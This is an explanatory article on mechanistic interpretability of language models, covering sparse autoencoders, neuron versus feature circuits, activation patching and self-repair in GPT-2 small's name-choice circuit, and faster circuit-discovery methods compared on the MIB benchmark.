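The texts that weakly activate a neuron often seem to have little in common because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both plural nouns and comments in Python code. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

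Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Plural nouns produce the activations (1, 0), dates produce (0, 1), and code comments produce (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron fires for both plural nouns and code comments, so no single label fits it. But each of the three directions has one meaning, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find such directions.

An autoencoder learns from a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. It turns a vector *x* into a long list of feature activations $f_i$, none of them negative, and rebuilds the vector from them:

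$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, which researchers call a feature, and *b* is a constant. In the classic version, training minimises the error plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. If the two neurons have activations of (1.2, 1.6), they could represent code comments at strength 2, or plural nouns at 1.2 together with dates at 1.6. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the first has a total strength of 2 and the second 2.8, so the penalty favours code comments. This is correct only if concepts are sparse. If the text contained several plural nouns and a date, the autoencoder would identify a code comment that wasn't there.

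Researchers then analyse features the same way as neurons. They collect the passages that activate each feature most and have a model describe them. All the problems with top passages and descriptions therefore apply to features too.

### Do features beat neurons?

Huang and colleagues concluded that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding a model's behaviour, because concepts are spread over many of them. This is one reason to study features instead. Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo that spreading, and researchers have found features with quite specific descriptions, such as one for German plural endings. Autoencoders also work on the residual stream and the outputs of attention blocks, which have no neurons.

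The main objection to sparse autoencoder features is that they describe an approximation of the model. An autoencoder never rebuilds its input perfectly, and whatever it misses stays in an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept can also be divided among several features (feature splitting), and a general feature can fail to fire where a more specific one does (absorption), so a feature for animals might stay at zero on "spider". In their survey, Barez and colleagues also list features that never fire, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. Sparse autoencoders also don't consistently outperform simpler methods in practical tasks.

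Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with features were unfair to neurons. A widely used benchmark had compared features with the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream, like the units in the BERT study. Switching to neuron activations, measured one step earlier, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The task was to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated effect on the logit difference between the two forms. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. Their main measure was

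$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where *m* is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact and with the whole model intact. If these are 3.6, 0 and 4, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9. A second measure checks that the behaviour disappears when only the circuit's activations are averaged.

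When the researchers used integrated gradients for ranking, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features did. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which uses the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The comparison favoured the autoencoders in one way, because their circuits could include the error term as a component.

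This is good evidence that features don't automatically produce smaller circuits than neurons, at least for a simple grammatical task. It doesn't settle whether neurons are easier to understand. A circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons may be much harder to read than one of 200 clear features, and Arora and colleagues accept that their circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Ye and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons recognised properties of a text almost as well as features did leaves the same question open. Since neurons come with the model and features need extra training, it makes sense to try neurons first and then check how much any new set of features adds.

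### The most active neuron may contribute little

A neuron's activation on a prompt is a poor guide to its share in the prediction. The contribution also depends on how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the gradient of the logit difference measures this, including effects that pass through later layers. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the contribution. Here are two made-up neurons for the sentence about Mary and John:

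| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the prompt | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Gradient of the logit difference | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Activation on the counterfactual prompt | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Change in activation × gradient | 0 | 1.04 |

Neuron B contributes four times as much as neuron A, even though A fires four times as strongly. The last two rows compare the prompt with one where the right answer is "John". Neuron A has the same activation on both, perhaps because it responds to any sentence about a shop, so its activation can't be the reason the model predicts one name rather than the other. These figures are gradient estimates, whereas activation patching tests a neuron's effect directly.

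Older tools such as Ecco show the neurons that fire most, whereas the LM Transparency Tool lists those that contribute most at a chosen step. Tufanov and colleagues, who designed the tool, reason that many components are "dormant" except in particular cases, so a user should examine a neuron's function on a prompt where that neuron matters.

A description based on activating text leaves out the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or help to count sentences. The passages that activate it most would be the same in either case.

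Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether descriptions identify neurons that affect behaviour. For example, one could take neurons described as responding to years and copy their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should now output 2001. The actual tests covered numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, with tasks such as changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Only those described as responding to numbers had a greater effect.

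Neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the words in question had much larger effects than either group. The neurons as a whole also strongly affected every task. So the information passed through the neurons, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones carried it. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues did find a neuron that could change the model's answers, and they chose it by its contribution to those answers instead of its description. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. One neuron in layer 23 contributed strongly to the answers, and its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the model's top answer from the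 capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The two studies used different models and tasks, so the choice of neurons may not be the only reason their results differ.

For the question about Dallas, the automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", and multiplied the activations of each group by a factor chosen between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. But one neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The descriptions alone give little reason to connect either neuron with the answer.

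## Why do these tools not show which parts of the computation mattered?

Arora and colleagues identified the neuron that let them switch Llama's answers by its estimated contribution, not its description. Tufanov and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the existing packages for input attribution, vocabulary projection and neuron analysis could neither extract the relevant part of a model's computation nor indicate how important each component was.

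A single prompt is enough to test this claim. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that produce this answer. We can compare their findings with what the other tools show.

### Four readings of one sentence

Input attribution would probably give its highest contrastive scores to "Mary" and the second "John". This is an inference from Wang and colleagues' account, in which the model rules out the name that occurs twice. The scores would correctly identify two words that mattered, but they wouldn't show that the model copies "Mary" and uses the second "John" to decide what not to copy.

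*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) gives logit-lens readings for this exact prompt, using a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph and labels each vector with its top token. At the last position, "Mary" first becomes the top token in the input to the attention block of layer 10, counting layers from 0. That block's output has "John" as its top token, with "Mary" second at about 2 per cent. After the model adds this output to the residual stream, "Mary" has almost 93 per cent. The readings show when the answer appears, but not which earlier steps led to it.

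Katz and Belinkov projected the output of single heads and found some with "Mary" among their top tokens, and one in layer 10 that ranks "Mary" last in the vocabulary. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who measured which heads affect the logits directly rather than through other heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) raise the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", while 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. The claim that the older tools could not indicate importance is therefore too strong for direct contributions. But all five heads are in the last three layers, and their contributions don't explain why they attend to "Mary".

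Collections of activating text help least here, because they describe neurons and Wang and colleagues' explanation consists entirely of attention heads. The feed-forward blocks also matter, though. Replacing the first block's output with an average reverses the model's preference, but replacing any other single block's output has little effect. Replacing the outputs of all the blocks after the first gives a logit difference of −1.1. The passages that activate neurons most strongly might show that some neurons in the first block respond to names, but they couldn't show that this block is indispensable and the next one isn't.

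### Effects that pass through other heads

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the output changes when we replace the component's value and hold all other components at their original values. The total effect is how much the output changes when we let later components respond to the replacement. Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect, with the final divisor held fixed.

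The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at "to", so a head that operates at the second "John" has no direct effect on the next word. Another head must first carry the information to that position. Direct logit attribution therefore assigns no credit to the heads that detect the repeated name.

Even a head that operates at "to" can have almost no direct effect if it works by changing where a later head attends. The later head's attention weights depend on how well its query, computed from the residual stream at "to", matches the key computed from each earlier position. The vector that the first head adds to the stream can change this query, and so determine the answer, without directly raising any token's score.

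Suppose the stream has a third coordinate, which W_U ignores. A late head gives "Mary" and the first "John" a matching score of 1 each, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Full weight on "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference and full weight on "John" would subtract 3, so the head contributes 0. Now an earlier head writes (0, 0, 1), which lowers the score of "John" by 2 through the late head's query matrix. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the late head contributes 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3 = 2.3. The earlier head has a total effect of 2.3, but its direct effect is 0 because multiplying its output by W_U gives zero for every token.

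GPT-2 small has four heads of this kind in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), their main signal directs later heads' attention away from the first name or the second, depending on which one is repeated. No vocabulary token corresponds to that signal. These heads are easy to misdescribe. In an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 wrote that they suppress the subject's logit, but they do so mainly by changing where later heads attend.

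### Measuring a total effect

To measure a total effect, we have to change the component and run the rest of the model again, as activation patching does. It takes three runs: the original prompt, the counterfactual prompt (in which Mary gives the drink), and the original prompt again with one head's output replaced by the one saved from the counterfactual run. Each run gives a logit difference, LD, between "Mary" and "John". The normalised effect puts the patched one on a common scale:

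$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch changed nothing, and 0 means that it moved the output fully to the counterfactual result. If the three differences are 1.8 (patched), −3.6 (counterfactual) and 3.6 (original), the effect is 5.4/7.2 = 0.75, so the patch moved the output a quarter of the way to the counterfactual result. A value above 1 means that the head's original output had counted against "Mary". If we instead copy the original output into the counterfactual run, 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

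In the toy model of Paris and Rome, the middle state is (0.2, 1.0), the last layer swaps the two coordinates, and the logit for "Paris" ends up 0.8 higher than the logit for "Rome". Suppose we replace the middle state with (1.0, 0.2), taken from a run on a counterfactual prompt. The last layer turns it into (0.2, 1.0), and the logit difference falls from 0.8 to −0.8. The normalised effect is 0, so the middle state was decisive, even though its share under direct logit attribution was −0.8, which suggested that it counted against "Paris".

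The direct and total effects of this patch have opposite signs. If we hold the last layer's addition at its original value, (0.8, −0.8), the final vector is (1.8, −0.6) and the difference rises to 2.4, so the direct effect is +1.6, while the total effect is −1.6. Patching also shows whether the last layer swaps the coordinates or adds (0.8, −0.8) on every prompt, which the logit lens did not show. If it added the same vector every time, the patched model would give a difference of 2.4, not −0.8.

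### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to chosen later components. They first looked for heads that affect the logits without going through other heads, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

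They found 26 heads in seven classes. The last column follows from the heads' positions and measured direct effects:

| Class | Heads | Works at | Role | Direct effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position | None |
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" | None |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Use that record to signal the repetition | None |
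| S-Inhibition | 4 | "to" | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" | Small |
| Name Mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it | Large, for "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | "to" | Push against the name they attend to | Large, against "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | "to" | Mostly copy names when the Name Movers are disabled | Small until then |

The 13 heads in the first four classes, half of the circuit, have little or no direct effect on the output. A user who ranked heads by their direct contributions would find the heads that write the name but miss these 13, which determine what that name is.

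To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and left the feed-forward blocks intact. The logit difference was still 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. This shows that the circuit can do most of the task, but not that it includes everything the model uses. A smaller version with only 13 heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. When the researchers searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, so the full model evidently uses components that the circuit lacks.

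The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

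### A different counterfactual gives a different result

Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of all four S-Inhibition Heads from several kinds of counterfactual prompt into the original run. The example prompts here show only the names, and the figures are averages over many sentences:

| Source of the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its place among the first two names | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
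| Mary and John … John (no patch) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

The last patch almost completely reverses the model's preference, strong evidence that these four heads determine the choice of name. The position of the repeated name matters more than its identity. Adding or subtracting 2.31 for the position and 0.99 for the name fits the results well. But a researcher who tried only "John and Mary … Mary" would have seen the difference drop by half and concluded that the heads were moderately important.

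Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what a component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a whole circuit. All the prompts in the table have a name as the right answer, so none of these patches can find the components that make the model predict a name at all. GPT-2 small is less reliable at predicting a name than at choosing between the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on this task, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent. The lower figure presumably counts an answer as correct only if "Mary" beats every other token, not just "John".

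The mechanism can also vary with the original prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced sparse-autoencoder features through GPT-2 small for both orders of the names. A feature for a name right after "and" helps the Name Movers locate "Mary" in "John and Mary", but it can't identify the right name in "Mary and John". Averages over both orders, such as those in the original study, would hide this difference. Results also may not carry over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

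### What to put in place of the original value

Researchers can also replace a head's output with zero or an average, rather than with a value from another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. An average avoids this problem but keeps whatever all the averaged prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over ordinary sentences of the task would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice.

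Another option is to add random noise to the embedding of an important word. On this task, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* usually added noise to the second "John", with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model may still give the right answer if the noise is even slightly too weak.

The replacement can also change the divisor in the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the divisor on all these tokens, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text reduced the divisor on 91 per cent of them. Setting another head in the same layer to zero sometimes changed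 the divisor in a way that raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's output had been raising that logit.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they disabled all three Name Movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. The Backup Name Movers had taken over, and the two Negative Name Movers pushed less strongly against "Mary", with one even switching to support it. From this test alone, the heads that normally write the answer would seem almost irrelevant.

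McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. A later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than it had before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of only about 0.6.

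Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that can cope with the loss. However, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text, replacing one head at a time. They define it as

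$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which means later parts of the model have made up 60 per cent of the loss. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so we cannot correct a patching result by a fixed factor.

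Possibly 30 per cent of this repair comes from the final divisor, without any other component changing its behaviour. The divisor shrinks when we remove a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, and this scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2 per cent, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

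Self-repair also makes it unclear what it means for a component to matter. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact model or the one that would have replaced it. The Name Movers wrote most of the preference for "Mary", yet the model would have preferred "Mary" without them. The first fact describes their direct effect and the second their total effect, and an explanation of the prediction needs both.

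### Components that work together

Backup heads behave like the either-word function, in which one of two inputs is enough. If two heads can each produce the answer, overwriting either one in the original run has no effect, so a search that overwrites one head at a time finds neither. Restoring either head in the counterfactual run brings the answer back, so a search that restores one head at a time finds both. If both heads are necessary, only the overwriting search finds them. Researchers who don't know how components combine therefore need to patch in both directions.

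Restoring a late component can also hide the earlier ones it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If we restore only the neuron's activation in a run on unrelated words, the model predicts "Prize" again, because the saved activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. We could then wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

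### One run for every component

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) considers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at four positions in these sentences, which gives 576 places to test. Testing every pair for interactions would take 165,600 patches, each needing its own forward pass on every prompt in the sample.

Each of these passes takes longer in a larger model. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), one evaluation of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 sentences took 8 minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, 576 evaluations would take 77 hours. Calculating gradients for the same task took 19 minutes, which is why researchers are interested in methods that estimate the effects of patches instead of measuring each one.

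## Can the parts that mattered be found without testing each one?

In GPT-2 small, 157 parts write to the residual stream. Their outputs can reach later parts or the logits through 11,611 connections, or edges. ACDC, an automatic search for circuits, patches these edges, working backwards from the output. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explains that this takes a separate forward pass for every edge. Four faster approaches replace most of these passes with a similarity measure, a gradient, a substitute model or a trained mask.

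### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat a forward pass as a graph. Each node is the vector at one position after one block, and each edge is one of the vectors that the model added up to produce it. The search starts from the final vector at the last position. It scores every vector in that sum, keeps those above a threshold τ, and then does the same for the nodes they came from, until it reaches the prompt. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the score is

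$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A vector counts as important if it is close to the total.

In the miniature model from the first section, the embedding (1, 1), the attention head's output (1.5, 0) and the feed-forward block's output (0.5, 1) add up to (3, 2), which has a length of 5. The embedding is 3 away from this total and the other two are 3.5 away, so the proximities are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and the importances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their shares of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" were 0.5, 1.5 and 0. The head and the feed-forward block have equal importance, although of the two only the head raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John".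 The formula doesn't use W_U, so the routes account for the final vector as a whole and are the same for every candidate token. A vector that points against the total, such as (−1, 0), has an importance of 0, even if it removes something that would have changed the answer.

Ferrando and Voita split each attention head's output by source position, so an edge can show which word the head drew information from. They leave feed-forward blocks whole, which is one reason these blocks usually score higher than single heads.

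The method needs one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds on 50 sentences like the one about Mary and John, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, and describe it as about 100 times faster than patching. They took the ACDC time from the ACDC paper, so the hardware may differ, but their method is clearly much faster. The LM Transparency Tool uses it to extract the relevant part of a computation.

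On these sentences, the routes consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included several heads that appeared for almost every sentence. Most of these extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, which suggests that they perform general functions that any such sentence requires. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both methods, also found that the routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

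Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the counterfactual. Their example is the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. When they compared this with sentences where the first year ends in 01, the same heads were important in both. When the first year ended in 00 instead, the heads for comparing numbers became less important. A year ending in 01 still rules out 00, so the model still has to compare numbers. But they got these results by subtracting the scores of their own method, which evidently also depends on the counterfactual when used this way.

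The method can also be used on ordinary text that has no counterfactual. In 1,000 sentences from the web, Ferrando and Voita found that heads that draw mainly from the previous token were among the most important in almost every Llama 2 layer that has them. They also found that the first full stop in a text usually passes through most layers nearly unchanged, even when it belongs to an abbreviation such as "St."

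The method's main weakness is that it treats attention weights as constants. It can trace what a head moved from "Mary", but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John". The S-Inhibition Heads, which steer that attention, can still appear in the routes because they write to the residual stream at "to". But their importance reflects how close their output is to the total at that position, not how much they changed the later heads' attention.

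### Attribution patching

Attribution patching keeps the counterfactual prompt but estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

$$\text{effect}_{u \to v} \approx (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

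Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the original and counterfactual prompts, $a_v$ is the input of *v*, and *m* is the number being explained, usually the logit difference. The last row of the earlier comparison of neurons A and B comes from the same calculation.

One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all 11,611 edges. The software then sorts the edges by the size of their estimates and keeps the top *k* as the circuit.

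The estimates fail where the gradient doesn't predict the effect of a large change well. Syed and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original output. This divergence is 0 when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum for the unchanged model and every gradient is 0. The method would find no important edges.

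Saturation causes the same problem with ordinary measures such as the logit difference. Integrated gradients are again the remedy, this time with the counterfactual prompt as the baseline.

There are two ways to apply this inside a model. The first mixes only the token embeddings of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything else. The second mixes the internal values, one layer at a time. With five steps in GPT-2 small, the first takes 5 passes and the second takes 60.

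Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced the embedding version in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They found that it gave more faithful circuits than plain attribution patching on many tasks, though circuits chosen by real patching were still better in some cases. They also found that a circuit can share many edges with a reference circuit and still reproduce the behaviour poorly, so overlap with a known circuit is a weak test of a method.

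### Attribution graphs

The methods described so far rank heads, blocks and edges, each of which may do several unrelated things. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which connect learned features instead. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats this approach as a separate branch of circuit discovery, based on "replacement models".

In the replacement model, transcoders take the place of the feed-forward blocks. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

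To explain one prediction, the researchers run the original model and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. The connections between features are then linear, so a feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its weight to a feature for "Austin" is 0.4, the edge between them has a value of 0.8. The graph runs from the prompt tokens through the features to the logits, and the software removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

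Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders leave an error term, which the software adds back so that the numbers match the original model on that prompt. Suppose the feed-forward block in the miniature writes (0.5, 1) and the features account for (0.4, 0.2), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.8). Since W_U has the column (0, 1) for "John", the block adds 1.0 to that logit, with 0.2 coming from the features and 0.8 from the error term. An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace this 0.8 back to the prompt or say what it represents. A graph can therefore match the model's output exactly without explaining it.

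Freezing the attention weights leaves a second gap, which information flow routes also have. A graph of the sentence about Mary and John wouldn't show what turned attention away from "John". The replacement model might also reach the right output by different steps from the original, so researchers test a graph by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

### Learning which parts to keep

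Mask learning treats the search for a circuit as a training problem. Every component gets a mask value α between 0 and 1, which mixes the value it computes with its value from the counterfactual prompt:

$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{computed}} + (1 - \alpha)\, h_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

Each component has a mask value α. At α = 1 the component works normally, and at α = 0 it is fully patched. Training adjusts the masks to preserve the model's original answer while the model's weights stay fixed. A penalty on the mask values usually keeps the circuit small, but researchers have to tune the penalty's strength, and finding a circuit of a different size means training again.

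Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the penalty and train for all sizes at once. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, since each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method learns one score $s_i$ per component, starting from 0, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random size *k* between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Draw a pair of prompts, one original and one counterfactual.
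3. Find the constant *c* for which the mask values $\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c)$ add up to *k*.
4. Run the original prompt with each component mixed according to its mask value.
5. Measure how well the model still prefers the original answer, calculate the gradient for each score and adjust the scores.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before it is applied, the same constant is added to every score so that the resulting mask values sum to the budget, k. Take three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1, the constant is about −1.11 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For k = 2, the constant is about 1.11 and the mask values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every value without changing their order. After training, the researcher ranks the components by score and cuts the list at any length, keeping the components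 above the cut in full and removing the rest entirely.

A component's score rises if restoring its own value would help the answer more than restoring the average component. Because other components are partly patched at the same time, the method can find parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two heads is enough, as in the either-word function min(1, x₁ + x₂). In the intact model both gradients are 0, so attribution patching finds neither head. With mask values of 0.3 each, the sum is 0.6, below the cap, and both gradients are 1.

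This method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start all scores are equal, so every component has the same mask value *t*, and different budgets correspond to different points between the counterfactual prompt and the original. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are the integrated gradients scores, weighted by 6t(1 − t) along the path, minus their average. The weight is 1.5 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the components no longer share one mask value.

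The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Matryoshka scores. It concerns methods whose scores add up to the change in output, whereas adding 10 to every Matryoshka score would change nothing. Arora and colleagues also note that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended training directly on the user's question. The method still needs testing, because falling outside the theorem's scope doesn't guarantee good scores.

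Training used 500 prompt pairs for whole components and 5,000 for edges, with one backward pass per pair. It produces a single ranking for the whole set of prompts, so it identifies the parts that matter for that type of task rather than for one particular answer. The other three approaches can work on a single prompt. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second network to score each example separately, but have not yet done so.

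### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, each new method came with its own tests, which made the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out a common benchmark with fixed prompts, counterfactuals and measures, and a leaderboard that scores submissions on a private test set. The tasks are:

- choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John
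- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer given in the prompt
- answering multiple-choice science questions from school tests, in an easy and a hard set.

The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is used for every task. GPT-2 small, for example, is used only for the name task because it answers just 6 per cent of the colour questions correctly.

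The benchmark measures faithfulness with the ratio described earlier for circuits of neurons. The ratio is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with everything patched, and 1 if it produces the full model's logit difference. Mueller and colleagues calculate it for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The first measure, CPR, is the area under this curve, where higher is better. It is higher for circuits that contain the components that help the answer. The second, CMD, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, where 0 is best. It is lower for circuits that match the full model, including the components that work against the answer.

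Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to do the name task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. For this model, the score is the chance that a true edge ranks above an edge from outside the circuit. The table gives results for the name task:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
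| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients (embeddings) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Mask learning (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. It even beat real patching on Qwen, although it only estimates what real patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran real patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how large the difference between separate and joint effects can be.

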